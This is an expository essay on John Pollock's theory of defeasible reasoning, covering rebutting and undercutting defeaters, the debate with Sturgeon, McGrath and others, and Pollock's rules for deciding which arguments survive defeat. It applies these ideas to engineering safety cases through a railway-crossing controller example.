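# John Pollock's Rebutting and Undercutting Defeaters, and Their Use in Safety Cases

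## Defeasible reasoning, Pollock's work and safety cases

Defeasible reasoning supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. New information can require the reasoner to give up the conclusion while keeping every premise. Most everyday inference is defeasible, as is most inference in science, law and engineering. The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) worked out one of the most detailed accounts of defeasible reasoning. He is best known for distinguishing two kinds of defeaters, which are pieces of information that can overturn a defeasible argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand.

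Engineers later borrowed the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters for safety cases, the structured arguments they use to try to show that a system is safe. A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is true, and Pollock's theory is about such failures. Such an argument has to be set out before anyone can judge it, and setting it out requires a few of Pollock's more basic ideas.

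### Deductive and defeasible inference

If the premises of a deductive argument are all true, its conclusion must also be true. Suppose someone reasons that the swan on the pond is either white or black, that it is not black, and that it is therefore white. If the swan turns out to be grey, the first premise was false. Nobody can rationally reject the conclusion while accepting both premises.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, a survey chapter from late in his career, Pollock contrasted this with an inductive argument. An observer sees a number of swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. The observer then sees a black swan in Australia and has to give up the conclusion. The black swan gives no reason to retract any of the earlier observations, so the argument fails even though its premises still hold. The conclusion was also reasonable given the evidence available before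 the trip.

Pollock called the links in an argument reasons, and *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) divides them into two classes. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion. A prima facie reason (the Latin means "at first sight") creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which a defeater can remove. Prima facie reasons can still be strong. For example, if someone lets go of a bunch of keys, that is only a prima facie reason to think the keys will fall, but it is a very good one.

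A single argument often mixes prima facie and conclusive steps. For example, an animal looks like a penguin, so it is a penguin; penguins are birds, so it is a bird. The step from looks to penguin is prima facie, and the step from penguin to bird is conclusive. If the animal turns out to be a lifelike toy, the reasoner must give up both conclusions, but only because the first step failed. Prakken and Horty point out in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument* that Pollock allowed defeaters to attack only the defeasible links. Labelling every link therefore helps a critic find the ones that are open to attack.

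### The patterns Pollock took as basic

Pollock held that people draw most of their prima facie reasons from a few general patterns rather than inventing new ones for each subject. He wrote out formal rules for at least the five patterns below. The memory example adapts one from the Gifford Lectures' *Appendix* on his theory of justification; the other examples are his own.

| Pattern | Premise | Conclusion |
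|---|---|---|
| Perception | The wall looks grey. | The wall is grey. |
| Memory | A hiker seems to remember seeing the moon from the canyon floor. | The hiker did see it from there. |
| Induction | All the mammals that biologists have observed are warm-blooded. | All mammals are warm-blooded. |
| Statistical syllogism | Dropped objects usually fall, and these keys are about to drop. | The keys will fall. |
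| Temporal projection | The clock on the first tower read 2:45 a moment ago. | It still reads about 2:45. |

Each of these can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. Poor light can make a white wall look grey, and a tornado can carry off the keys.

The statistical syllogism has the most exact form. In *Epistemology*, a set of written answers to interview questions, Pollock stated that if the probability that a G is an F is at least r, where r is greater than 0.5, and c is a G, then there is a prima facie reason to believe that c is an F. The reason grows stronger as r rises. He added that the properties must be "projectible", which roughly means that people can generalise about them from instances. He admitted that nobody had managed to say exactly which properties are projectible.

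Temporal projection is the least familiar pattern, and people rarely notice themselves using it. Pollock's example is a person in a courtyard between two clock towers who wants to know whether the clocks agree. The person reads one, turns round, reads the other, and reports that they do. Nobody can look at both at once, so the report assumes that the first clock did not jump while the person was turning. The pattern has limits: that it is 3 p.m. now is no reason to think that it will be 3 p.m. in an hour. It also weakens with time. If a proposition that is true at one moment has probability ρ of being true one unit of time later, then on Pollock's assumptions the probability that it is true after Δt units is

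½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½

which sinks towards one half. With ρ at 0.99 per day, an observation that is a hundred days old supports its conclusion with a probability of only about 0.57. The exact figure depends on assumptions that many real cases will not meet (the formula treats a change back as no less likely than the original change), but the general lesson holds for any argument that leans on old inspection records.

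### Why deduction is not enough

Pollock thought we could not do without these patterns by adding premises until every argument becomes deductive. In *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) he called it "logically impossible to reason successfully about the world around us" by deduction alone. Hitchcock (1999), who found the argument "absolutely convincing", reviews the grounds for it in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*: no set of statements about how things look entails a statement about how they are, and no set of observed cases entails a generalisation about all cases.

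The premise that whatever looks grey is grey would supply the missing link, but it is false. To make it true, the reasoner would have to list its exceptions, and the list has no end. Researchers in artificial intelligence met this problem in the late 1960s, when they tried to predict the results of actions by deduction. Their programs needed an axiom for each thing that an action leaves unchanged. Moving a toy block, for instance, does not change its colour unless an open can of paint is balanced on top of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes a related point about scientific laws. People know that these laws have exceptions which they have not yet met and may be unable to imagine, so anyone who claimed to list them all would be claiming more than anyone knows.

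Pollock argued that induction cannot supply temporal projection, the presumption that things stay much as they were, so induction is not the only pattern of reasoning that must be taken on trust. To learn by induction that colours tend to last, a person must observe the same object at different times and find it the same colour. But the person recognises it as the same object partly by its colour, shape and position. If a chair and a desk could swap all their visible properties while nobody was looking, the owner would take each for the other. So the person must already presume that things stay much the same before any induction about stability can start.

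Pollock rejected the alternative of assigning each belief a probability and using the probability calculus to decide what to accept. He objected that this would make it impossible to reason from many premises at once. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and is 99% sure of each recorded answer. If degrees of justification work like probabilities and the premises are independent, the pollster can be only 37% sure that all the answers are correct (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and so has no right to report the total. Pollock thought this absurd, but it is less absurd than he claimed, particularly when lives depend on a hundred pieces of evidence all being right. Hitchcock also notes that Pollock did not answer the standard "Dutch book" argument for treating degrees of confidence as probabilities, according to which a person whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability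 will accept bets that are sure to lose overall.

The case against pure deduction is strong, and the case against probability is weaker, but neither shows that these particular patterns of reasoning are the right ones. Pollock defended the patterns in *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (1986) by arguing that the rules for using a concept in reasoning make it the concept it is. Having the concept "red" partly consists in treating something's looking red as a prima facie reason to think that it is red. People who reasoned by other rules would have a different concept, rather than a mistaken view of red.

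*Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, from the Gifford Lectures, describes a difficult case for this view. A man called Paul has a brain lesion, and whenever he has the experience that normally goes with hearing church bells, he concludes that whatever is causing it is orange. On one occasion he happens to be right. He has followed his own rules, but he plainly does not know that the thing is orange. The example is aimed at Pollock's account of knowledge, and Pollock could have replied that Paul has some other concept in place of "orange". Even so, it is hard to believe that a rule is good merely because somebody reasons by it. That reply is also not available for the rules that engineers use. "Software that passes this test suite is fit for service" is not part of anyone's concept of software, so anyone who relies on it needs an argument for it.

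### From Hart to Pollock

The idea of defeasible reasoning goes back to Aristotle, who discussed generalisations that hold only "for the most part", although later logicians concentrated almost entirely on deduction. The term "defeasible" comes from law. In a paper to the Aristotelian Society in the late 1940s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a claim to have a contract can meet every condition in the standard definition and still fail because some further circumstance defeats it. Roderick Chisholm brought the term into the theory of knowledge in 1957. He argued that a person who seems to see something red may presume that something red is there, but that the presumption lapses if, say, all the light in the room is red. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin, also building on Hart, distinguished an argument's warrant, the rule that justifies the step from data to claim, from its rebuttals,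 the circumstances in which the rule does not apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Pollock at the end of this line, as Chisholm's heir, but Pollock recalled coming upon the problem of induction by himself at school. It horrified him for a couple of weeks, and then he decided that good reasons need not be deductive. He named Wittgenstein's remarks on "criteria" as probably the main influence on his early views. He first treated the subject in an appendix to his 1965 doctoral dissertation, and a paper on it followed in 1967.

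Pollock drew the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeat in "The Structure of Epistemic Justification" (1970). Computer scientists independently developed a similar distinction at the end of the decade, but it soon dropped out of their formal theories, which were simpler without it. Prakken and Horty credit Pollock's insistence with bringing it back. In *Knowledge and justification* (1974), Pollock applied prima facie reasons to the traditional problems of knowledge, with chapters on perception, memory and how people reidentify physical things. The argument about the chair and the desk comes from this book. Earlier philosophers had tried to define physical objects in terms of experiences, or minds in terms of behaviour. Pollock instead described how people reason from experiences to physical objects and from behaviour to minds.

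*Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* added a general account of how arguments interact. In Pollock's account, arguments start from mental states, above all perceptual and memory states, and an argument defeated by a second can be restored if a third defeats the second. The Gifford Lectures appendix criticises the book but describes its treatment of defeat as perhaps the fullest and most satisfactory then in existence. A second edition, written with Joseph Cruz, appeared in 1999. Pollock cited both editions for the view that the rules of reasoning are a kind of know-how, like a speaker's grasp of grammar.

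The paper "Defeasible Reasoning" (1987) gave the theory its first full formal statement in a journal that computer scientists read. In the later survey chapter of the same title, Pollock wrote that he had the formal theory in 1979 (in the interview he said 1978) but held it back because he knew nothing about artificial intelligence and assumed that nobody would be interested. In 1980 several AI researchers published their own theories under the name "nonmonotonic logic". Prakken and Horty judge that if Pollock had published at once, his would have been the first theory of defeasible reasoning based on arguments, and one of the first formal systems of any kind for such reasoning.

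*Cognitive Carpentry* made the theory part of a design for a complete rational agent that perceives, forms beliefs, likes or dislikes its situation and makes plans to improve it. The book also assigned strengths to reasons and replaced the earlier rule for deciding which conclusions survive, because that rule gave wrong results for arguments that defeat themselves. Pollock implemented much of the design in a computer program, OSCAR.

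### Safety cases and the first step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Similar arguments are written for security or reliability, and all of them are called "assurance cases". Each step has a claim, some evidence, and an inference rule by which the evidence supports the claim. A large case stacks many such steps under one top-level claim. Suppose a controller lowers the barrier at a railway crossing. The claim is that it will lower the barrier whenever a train approaches. The evidence is that it did so in all 5,000 simulated approaches. The rule is that a controller which succeeds in a large and realistic set of trials will succeed in service. The evidence could be accurate and the claim still false, since a controller that fails once in 10,000 approaches has about a 61% chance of completing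 5,000 trials without failing. Nearly all safety arguments can go wrong in this way, because their evidence comes from tests, inspections and past operation, while their claims are about how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Some steps are deductive, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But the step from "meets its specification" to "is safe" is defeasible, since the specification may have left something out.

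The first thing to do with any such argument is to write down the premises, the reason and the conclusion separately. For the crossing this gives:

- **Premises:** The controller lowered the barrier in all 5,000 simulated approaches. The simulated approaches resembled the ones that it will meet in service.
- **Reason (prima facie, by induction):** Success throughout a large set of trials that resemble service supports the expectation of success in service.
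- **Conclusion:** The controller will lower the barrier whenever a train approaches.

The second premise was not in the original evidence. It was implied by the word "realistic" in the rule, and arguments in ordinary prose often leave such premises unstated. Pollock gave the example of someone who doubts that all swans are white "because Herbert says so". Written out, the argument has three premises: that Herbert said it, that Herbert is an ornithologist, and that ornithologists are reliable about birds. He advised stating reasons in full wherever the aim is to understand how the reasoning works. Whether a premise is stated separately or left in the rule also affects how a critic should class an objection. If the likeness between simulator and railway is a premise, evidence that the simulator never modelled snow on the track is a reason to think that premise false, but if the likeness is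 left in the rule, the same evidence counts against the step from premises to conclusion.

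## How to tell which kind of defeater an objection is

The kind of defeater matters because each kind needs a different answer. A critic who finds a flaw in a test, such as the missing snow in the crossing simulator, has not shown that the system is dangerous, and a better test may answer the objection. If the critic has a record of an actual failure, improving the test will not answer it.

### Pollock's definitions

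Suppose that P is a prima facie reason for Q. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defined a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying Q. That reason can be deductive or defeasible. For example, the existence of a black swan entails that not all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, his testimony is also a rebutting defeater, but a defeasible one, because ornithologists make mistakes.

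An undercutting defeater for an inference from P to Q is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true. Pollock wrote this denial as P ⊗ Q and gave "P does not guarantee Q" as a shorthand reading. If several premises support Q together, P is all of them joined by "and".

Pollock's standard example concerns an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to think that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This is a reason to deny that the object would look red only if it were red, since a white object might look the same under these lights. It is not a reason to think that the object is some other colour, because red objects look red in red light too. The observer should therefore stop inferring the object's colour from how it looks, without inferring another colour instead.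 The observer needs both pieces of information, because learning about the lights would give no reason to doubt the inference to someone who didn't know what red light does.

The word "guarantee" can mislead, because no prima facie reason strictly guarantees its conclusion. A reader who took the word strictly could declare every defeasible argument undercut from the start. The remark that testing can never prove a system safe shows only that the crossing argument is defeasible, so it is not an undercutter. An undercutter has to give a reason why these premises are a poor guide to this conclusion in these circumstances. The engineers concluded that the barrier will come down whenever a train approaches, so the calculation that a controller which fails once in 10,000 approaches would probably pass all 5,000 trials gives such a reason. If they had concluded only that the controller fails less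 than once in 1,000 approaches, the calculation would not undercut their argument, because a controller that failed once in 1,000 approaches would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

Rebutting defeat normally works in both directions. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith says that it is not, each statement is a reason to deny what the other supports. An undercutting defeater works in only one direction. In Pollock's example, Herbert makes a claim about swans, and a reliable friend, Simon, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement undercuts the inference from Herbert's word to the claim, but Herbert's claim is no reason to doubt Simon. If two people call each other untrustworthy, there are two undercutters, one for each argument.

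Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, found exceptions to the symmetry of rebuttal. Suppose a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married and therefore not a bachelor. He is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor and therefore not married. The claim "married" contradicts "not married" but does not rebut it directly, because "not married" follows deductively from "bachelor" and a critic can attack only defeasible steps. The critic has to give a reason to deny that he is a bachelor. The same applies to any conclusion deduced from a doubtful intermediate claim.

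### The subproperty defeater

The statistical syllogism has an undercutter of its own, which Pollock called a subproperty defeater. Suppose someone infers that c is a G because c is an F and most Fs are Gs, but c is also an H, and

prob(G/F&H) ≠ prob(G/F)

that is, the probability of being a G is different among Fs that are also Hs. This undercuts the inference from F to G. The principle behind it is that a reasoner should use the most specific facts for which the probabilities are known.

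Prakken and Horty give an example in which the same information both undercuts an argument and supports a rebuttal. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, and Tweety is a bird, so presumably Tweety flies. But Tweety looks like a penguin, and an ornithologist says that most penguins cannot fly. This information undercuts the argument from birds in general. It also supports a second statistical syllogism, from penguins, to the conclusion that Tweety cannot fly, which rebuts the first argument. If exactly half of all penguins could fly, the information would still undercut the argument from birds, but it would give no reason to think that Tweety cannot fly.

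The formula contains "≠" rather than "<", so information that makes the conclusion more probable can also undercut the argument. If Tweety is a swallow, and 99% of swallows fly, this undercuts the argument from birds in general, even though its conclusion is very probably true. The reasoner then uses the better argument, the one from swallows. Likewise, a manufacturer's overall failure rate is the wrong figure for a sensor in a damp tunnel once somebody has measured a different rate, higher or lower, for sensors in those conditions.

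### Three questions to ask

With the crossing argument written out, a critic can put three questions to any objection.

1. **Does it give a reason to think that the conclusion is false?** If so, it is a rebutting defeater. A log from another line might show that the same controller once left the barrier up as a train approached.
2. **Does it give a reason to think that the step is unreliable in this case?** If so, it is an undercutting defeater. The engineers might have adjusted the controller over and over until it passed those same 5,000 approaches.
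3. **Does it give a reason to think that a premise is false?** If so, it is an undermining defeater. The simulator might have crashed after 4,200 approaches.

A simple test for a rebutting defeater is whether it would count against the conclusion even if nobody had made the argument. The log would count against the controller even if nobody had run a simulation, but the news about the adjustments would not. The test for an undercutting defeater is whether it weakens the argument even when every premise is granted. Suppose the controller passed and the approaches were like those in service. If its makers had fitted it to those approaches, it might have passed even if the conclusion were false.

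All three questions are worth asking even after the answer to one is "yes", because a single defeater can in principle both rebut and undercut, as McGrath (2021) notes in *Undercutting Defeat*. Other combinations also occur. If the log shows that the barrier stayed up in fog, and the simulator never produced fog, the log both rebuts the conclusion and gives a reason to doubt the premise that the simulated approaches resembled service.

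Prakken sorts the standard questions about expert opinion this way. The argument from expert opinion is that E is an expert in some domain, E asserts P, and P belongs to that domain, so P is true. Asking whether E is an expert in the domain, or what exactly E asserted, challenges a premise. Asking whether E is credible, personally reliable, or relying on evidence challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion. Asking whether other experts agree is a way to look for a rebuttal.

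### When the answer depends on the wording

Prakken and Horty treat a witness's saying something as a defeasible reason to believe it, and the witness's lack of credibility as an undercutter. So if an argument begins with "John says that the suspect hit the victim", evidence that John is a habitual liar undercuts the argument.

But suppose the argument begins with "The suspect hit the victim". John's lying is not a reason to think this premise false, because liars often tell the truth, and it has no bearing on any later step. The answer to all three questions is "no", even though the objection is a good one. This happens because the argument leaves out the step from John's testimony to the premise, which is the step the objection undercuts.

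*Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the manual for Pollock's program OSCAR, presents the same point as a design rule. A user can give OSCAR premises with a stated strength, and a premise of strength 1 counts as a necessary truth. A reason to deny a weaker premise can defeat it, but nothing can undercut it, because undercutting attacks an inference and OSCAR has not inferred the premise from anything. Anyone who writes "the software passed its tests" as a premise, when their only evidence is a contractor's report, hides the inference from the report to the test result, which is the step a critic would most want to examine.

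As with the missing snow, an extra premise can turn an undercutter into an underminer. Prakken and Horty call it unnatural to add premises everywhere, until every argument is deductive and every objection is aimed at a premise or the conclusion, though this may seem tidier. Their example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. These claims can all be true, and a person can accept them all without concluding either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. If an account allows attacks only on premises, it implies that at least one of the claims is false.

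### Premise attack and the confusion of names

Pollock's two categories do not include undermining, which is an attack on an argument's premises. According to Prakken and Horty, he left it out because he was interested only in what a reasoner can defeasibly infer from a consistent body of information. That restriction makes sense for a theory of inference, but it is less suitable for judging other people's arguments, whose premises are often false.

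Prakken's framework has all three kinds of attack and sorts premises into four types by how open they are to attack. Nobody can attack an axiom. An attack on an ordinary premise may or may not succeed, but an attack on an assumption always does. An argument that relies on the fourth type, an "issue", is unacceptable until somebody gives further support for the issue.

Authors use different names for these defeaters. Prakken and Horty warn that several researchers in computational argument, including Amgoud and Cayrol, and Besnard and Hunter, use "undercutting" for attacks on premises. In epistemology, Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, calls Pollock's undercutting defeaters "undermining" and his rebutting defeaters "overriding". Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, also uses these terms. There, the black swan is an "overrider", and "underminers"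 suggest that something was wrong with the source of a belief or with the way the person formed it. McGrath and most of the other philosophers in the debate below keep Pollock's "undercutting", but "undermining" in a philosophical paper does not necessarily mean an attack on a premise.

### Are two kinds enough?

Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are the only possible kinds. He argued for this inductively, on the grounds that he had reconstructed large blocks of reasoning using only these two. A single good counterexample would rebut his conclusion.

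Several AI researchers had proposed a further kind, "specificity" defeat, in which an argument that uses more information defeats one that uses less. Pollock replied that he knew of no intuitive example outside the statistical syllogism and a few similar kinds of inference, where subproperty defeaters or close relatives already cover those cases. His reply is convincing but limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* adds the "no reason defeater", which is roughly the realisation that one has no reason for a belief that needs one. This can apply to a person who already holds a belief, but a written argument at least offers a reason.

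The philosopher Scott Sturgeon raised a more serious difficulty in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, arguing that Pollock had misunderstood how undercutting works. One of his cases concerns a woman who tastes milk to see whether it has gone off. In the version that McGrath revised to meet an objection, she thinks she judges by taste alone, but in fact she judges by smell alone. She decides that the milk is fine, and then someone tells her, wrongly, that she is having a random hallucination of smell. This gives her a reason to deny that she would have that experience of smell unless the milk were fine, so it is an undercutter by Pollock's definition. Yet it seems reasonable for her to go on believing that the milk is fine, because as far as she knows she didn't judge it by smell.

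Sturgeon concluded that an undercutter works only in combination with a belief about what the challenged belief is based on. Learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a person's belief if and only if the person thinks the belief came from that source. A rebutting defeater works without any such additional belief. He supported the idea with an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington. A burglar plans to look for an alarm and to break in only if there is none. Before looking, the burglar thinks a break-in is much more likely if there is no alarm than if there is one. After looking and seeming to see an alarm, the burglar no longer thinks the chance of a break-in depends on whether the alarm is really there, because an alarm could affect the decision only through what the burglar saw, and the burglar has already looked. Sturgeon took this to show that people who learn something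 by observation also register that they learned it that way, and that undercutters depend on this second piece of knowledge.

Sturgeon also thought Pollock's definition too demanding. Someone might assume, for no reason, that how things look has nothing to do with how they are. Sturgeon held that such a person should still not trust her eyes. McGrath finds Albert Casullo's criticism of this case convincing. *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* mentions Casullo's related worry that if unjustified beliefs could be defeaters, irresponsible people could protect any belief by inventing defeaters for every objection to it. Pollock's requirement that a defeater be a reason seems worth keeping.

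Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejected Sturgeon's whole challenge, including the claim that the two kinds of defeat work differently. As McGrath reports the argument, Casullo imagines a person with one source that supports P and another that supports not-P to the same degree. Sturgeon has to say that this is enough for defeat, even if the person doesn't believe that the two sources are equally strong, because he thinks that rebutting needs no beliefs about one's own beliefs. Casullo sees no reason why undercutting should then need them.

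McGrath agrees that a rebutting defeater doesn't require beliefs about the sources of one's beliefs, partly because small children and animals presumably have rebutting defeaters without being able to think about such sources. On undercutting, he sides with Pollock in cases where someone infers one belief from another, and with Sturgeon in the rest. Suppose a pollster finds that 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen Texans say they will vote Republican, concludes that about 87% of Texans will, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins. She should give up the conclusion whether or not she has any view about what she based it on, and even if she wrongly thinks she based it on something else.

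McGrath offers two explanations. The first is that inferring a conclusion partly consists in taking the premises to support it, which the pollster is no longer entitled to do. If this "taking" is a further belief, it seems to need its own justification, and that threatens a regress. The second is that nobody should infer a conclusion from premises while having reason to doubt that they support it. This is hard to deny, but it comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain.

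McGrath agrees with Sturgeon that Pollock's account fails for beliefs that come straight from experience, and that such a belief is defeated by a reason to think it has an unreliable basis. McGrath calls this "higher-order defeat" and counts it as a third kind, because it depends on what the believer *thinks* the basis is, which may not be the real one. This view implies that if people see that an object is red without inferring it, then the red light, Pollock's favourite example of undercutting, is not undercutting. McGrath finds it surprising that defeat by abnormal lighting should require thoughts about one's own mind, and he uses such cases to argue that less of what we learn by perception is free of inference than philosophers commonly suppose.

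Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, suggests that both sides of the dispute may be right about different failings. A belief can be a poor response to a person's reasons, or it can fit badly with the person's other attitudes. Whether an undercutter needs a belief about sources depends on which of these failings is at issue. Graf (2025), in *The No-Defeater Clause*, holds that any belief counts as undefeated only if the person has higher-order evidence, roughly evidence about the standing of their own beliefs and evidence. McGrath's point about small children looks like a problem for that proposal, unless having such evidence demands much less than having beliefs about it.

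Written arguments are inferences, and Pollock's definition of undercutting works well for inferences. The critic of the crossing argument needs to ask only whether success in 5,000 trials supports the conclusion. The engineers' private reasons for confidence matter when an undercutter fails to persuade them. If they have been relying on the supplier's reputation, proof that the trials were worthless may not change their minds, and the critic will need to get the argument from that reputation written down as well.

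## How to work out which conclusions survive

An objection to an argument is itself an argument and can fail, so classifying the objections does not settle whether to accept the conclusion. Pollock wanted a rule for working out which conclusions a reasoner should believe, given all of the reasoner's arguments and the defeat relations among them. He drew the arguments and defeat relations in a single diagram, the inference graph. He revised the rule more than once, after finding examples it got wrong.

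### Defeating a defeater

Pollock combined his swan examples into one case with three arguments. Herbert's testimony and the observations of white swans rebut each other. Simon's statement undercuts Herbert's testimony, and nothing attacks Simon's statement.

Pollock's 1987 rule, which Prakken and Horty set out, works in levels. Every argument that does not defeat itself is "in" at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in unless an argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. The arguments that survive are those that stay in from some level onward. If all three arguments are equally strong, the result is as follows.

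| Argument | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations: all swans are white | in | out | in |
| Herbert: not all swans are white | in | out | out |
| Simon: Herbert is incompetent | in | in | in |

The argument from the observations is out at level 1 because Herbert's argument, which attacks it, was in at level 0. Herbert's argument is also out at level 1, and Simon's argument keeps it out at every later level. From level 2 on, the argument from the observations is therefore back in, and the reasoner may again believe that all swans are white. Simon's statement is called a defeater-defeater, and the conclusion is said to be reinstated.

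A reinstated argument is no stronger than it was before it was defeated. Simon gave no evidence about swans, so the reasoner has the same grounds as before Herbert spoke. Suppose a critic reports that the engineers adjusted the crossing controller until it passed its 5,000 trials, but the records then show that they adjusted a different controller. The original trials again provide as much support as they did before the report. If the report had been true, the engineers could have run 5,000 new trials, but these would have supported a new argument, and the old one would have stayed defeated.

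### Arguments that defeat each other

A simple rule settles the swan example without levels. An argument is defeated if an undefeated argument defeats it, and undefeated otherwise. Nobody attacks Simon, so we accept what he says, then reject what Herbert says, and then accept the observations.

Without Simon, there is no argument that the listener can assess first. Suppose that Jones and Smith, who disagree about whether it is raining, are equally reliable, and that the listener cannot look outside. The listener can't tell whether Jones's argument stands without knowing whether Smith's does, and vice versa. Pollock called such a case collective defeat. The listener should believe neither of them, so both arguments are defeated. Neither has an undefeated defeater, so the simple principle is also false here. The 1987 rule gets this right, because both arguments are in at level 0, out at level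 1, in at level 2, and keep alternating at higher levels.

Some researchers in artificial intelligence defended "credulous" reasoners, which pick one side of a tie at random, because doing something is often better than doing nothing. Pollock replied that they had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites may as well pick at random, but a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not, because treating the wrong one may be worse than waiting. A reasoner that settles ties in belief at random cannot tell these cases apart, because it keeps no record of the tie.

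Pollock treated Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox the same way. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the statistical syllogism gives a strong reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But one ticket must win, so for any given ticket, the reasons to believe that all the others will lose combine into a reason to believe that it will win, which rebuts the conclusion that it will lose. Pollock concluded that nobody should believe that a given ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. Kyburg disagreed, but Pollock had a good argument. Someone entitled to believe outright that a ticket would lose should refuse to buy it at any price, yet it would be foolish to refuse a one-dollar ticket when the prize is a billion dollars.

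The preface paradox looks similar to the lottery paradox but needs the opposite answer. An author has good grounds for every claim in a long book, but long books nearly always contain a mistake. If that defeated each claim, hardly any belief would survive. Colour vision is perhaps 99.9% reliable, so among 10,000 colour judgments the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99.99%. Pollock held that his theory could distinguish the two paradoxes. To argue against one claim in the book, a critic has to assume that all the others are true, and a book whose other claims are all true is not especially likely to contain a mistake, which gives a subproperty defeater for the critic's argument. In the lottery, by contrast, assuming that every other ticket loses makes it certain that this one wins.

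A safety case with hundreds of items of evidence is like the book. The remark that some of the evidence must be wrong does not defeat any particular item, but it may be a reason to doubt a top-level claim that depends on every item being right.

### Arguments that defeat themselves

Suppose a witness, John, says that the suspect hit the victim and that John himself is not credible. If the listener believes the second claim, then John's word is no reason to believe anything, including that claim.

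Prakken and Horty show that the 1987 rule gives the wrong result here. The full argument, from John's statement to the conclusion that his word supports nothing, is self-defeating, so it is never in. But the shorter argument, which stops at "John is not credible", has no other defeater, so it survives. John's testimony about the suspect also survives, because only the discarded argument attacked it. The listener therefore believes, on John's word alone, both that John is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim.

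The rule that Pollock published in 1994 and kept in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) works by labelling the steps of arguments as "defeated" or "undefeated":

- Premises that nothing attacks are undefeated.
- Any other step is undefeated if and only if all the steps it rests on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
- A step is defeated if and only if some step it rests on is defeated or some defeater of it is undefeated.

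A status assignment labels as many steps as possible without breaking these conditions. There may be several assignments, and an argument survives only if all its steps are undefeated in every one. The Jones and Smith example has two, one favouring each man, so neither argument survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* calls a step "provisionally defeated" if some assignments label it undefeated and others label it defeated, and "defeated outright" if none labels it undefeated.

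In John's case, "John is not credible" cannot be labelled either defeated or undefeated. If the claim is undefeated, so is the undercutter that follows from it, and that undercutter defeats the claim. If the claim is defeated, so is the undercutter, which leaves the claim undefeated. The only possible assignment leaves both blank. The testimony about the suspect must also stay blank, because its defeater is neither defeated nor undefeated. The testimony therefore no longer survives, and the listener should not rely on it.

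The new rule also fixed a problem that Pollock called "the lottery paradox paradox". Most people know about a lottery only from a source such as a newspaper. The conclusions that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the newspaper's report of a fair lottery, and the old rule treated this as enough to defeat the report. Under the new rule, the conclusion about one ticket is rejected in each of the million assignments, so no assignment is one in which every ticket loses, and the report is not defeated.

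The 1995 rule still treats circles of accusation differently depending on whether they have an odd or even number of members. Suppose Albert and Bob call each other unreliable, and Albert says that the suspect hit the victim while Donald says that he did not. The rule accepts neither Albert's account nor Donald's. Suppose instead that Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable. No consistent labelling of these accusations is possible, so they stay unlabelled. Albert's account can then no longer be labelled undefeated, and Donald's survives. It is hard to see why adding a third person to the circle should make Donald believable. Pollock wrote in 2001 that the different treatment of odd and even circles "has always bothered me", and he revised the rule again in *A Recursive Semantics for Defeasible Reasoning* (2009) to remove it. Prakken and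 Horty report that Trevor Bench-Capon disagrees, because he regards odd circles as paradoxes and even ones as dilemmas, which would justify treating them differently.

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published an abstract theory based only on which arguments defeat which. Pollock's 1987 rule is equivalent to Dung's "grounded" semantics if no argument defeats itself, and Pollock's 1995 rule is equivalent to Dung's "preferred" semantics. Roughly, grounded semantics accepts as few arguments as the defeat relations allow, and preferred semantics accepts as many as they allow.

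### How strong an argument has to be

So far all arguments have been equally strong. In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. If its premise has strength 0.8 and its reason has strength 0.9, the conclusion has strength 0.8. A defeater of strength 0.7 leaves the conclusion at 0.8, and one of strength 0.8 defeats it completely.

Pollock defended the weakest-link rule with the example of an engineer who uses a hundred independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. If valid deduction from justified beliefs always produces justified beliefs, then using more premises cannot by itself weaken the conclusion.

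Pollock also denied that two arguments for a conclusion justify it better than the stronger one does alone. His late paper *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* explains why two witnesses are still usually better than one. People know that independent reports that agree are usually true, and that fact supplies a third, stronger argument. But if Bill and Stew are known jokers who tell tall stories together, their agreement makes the story less credible.

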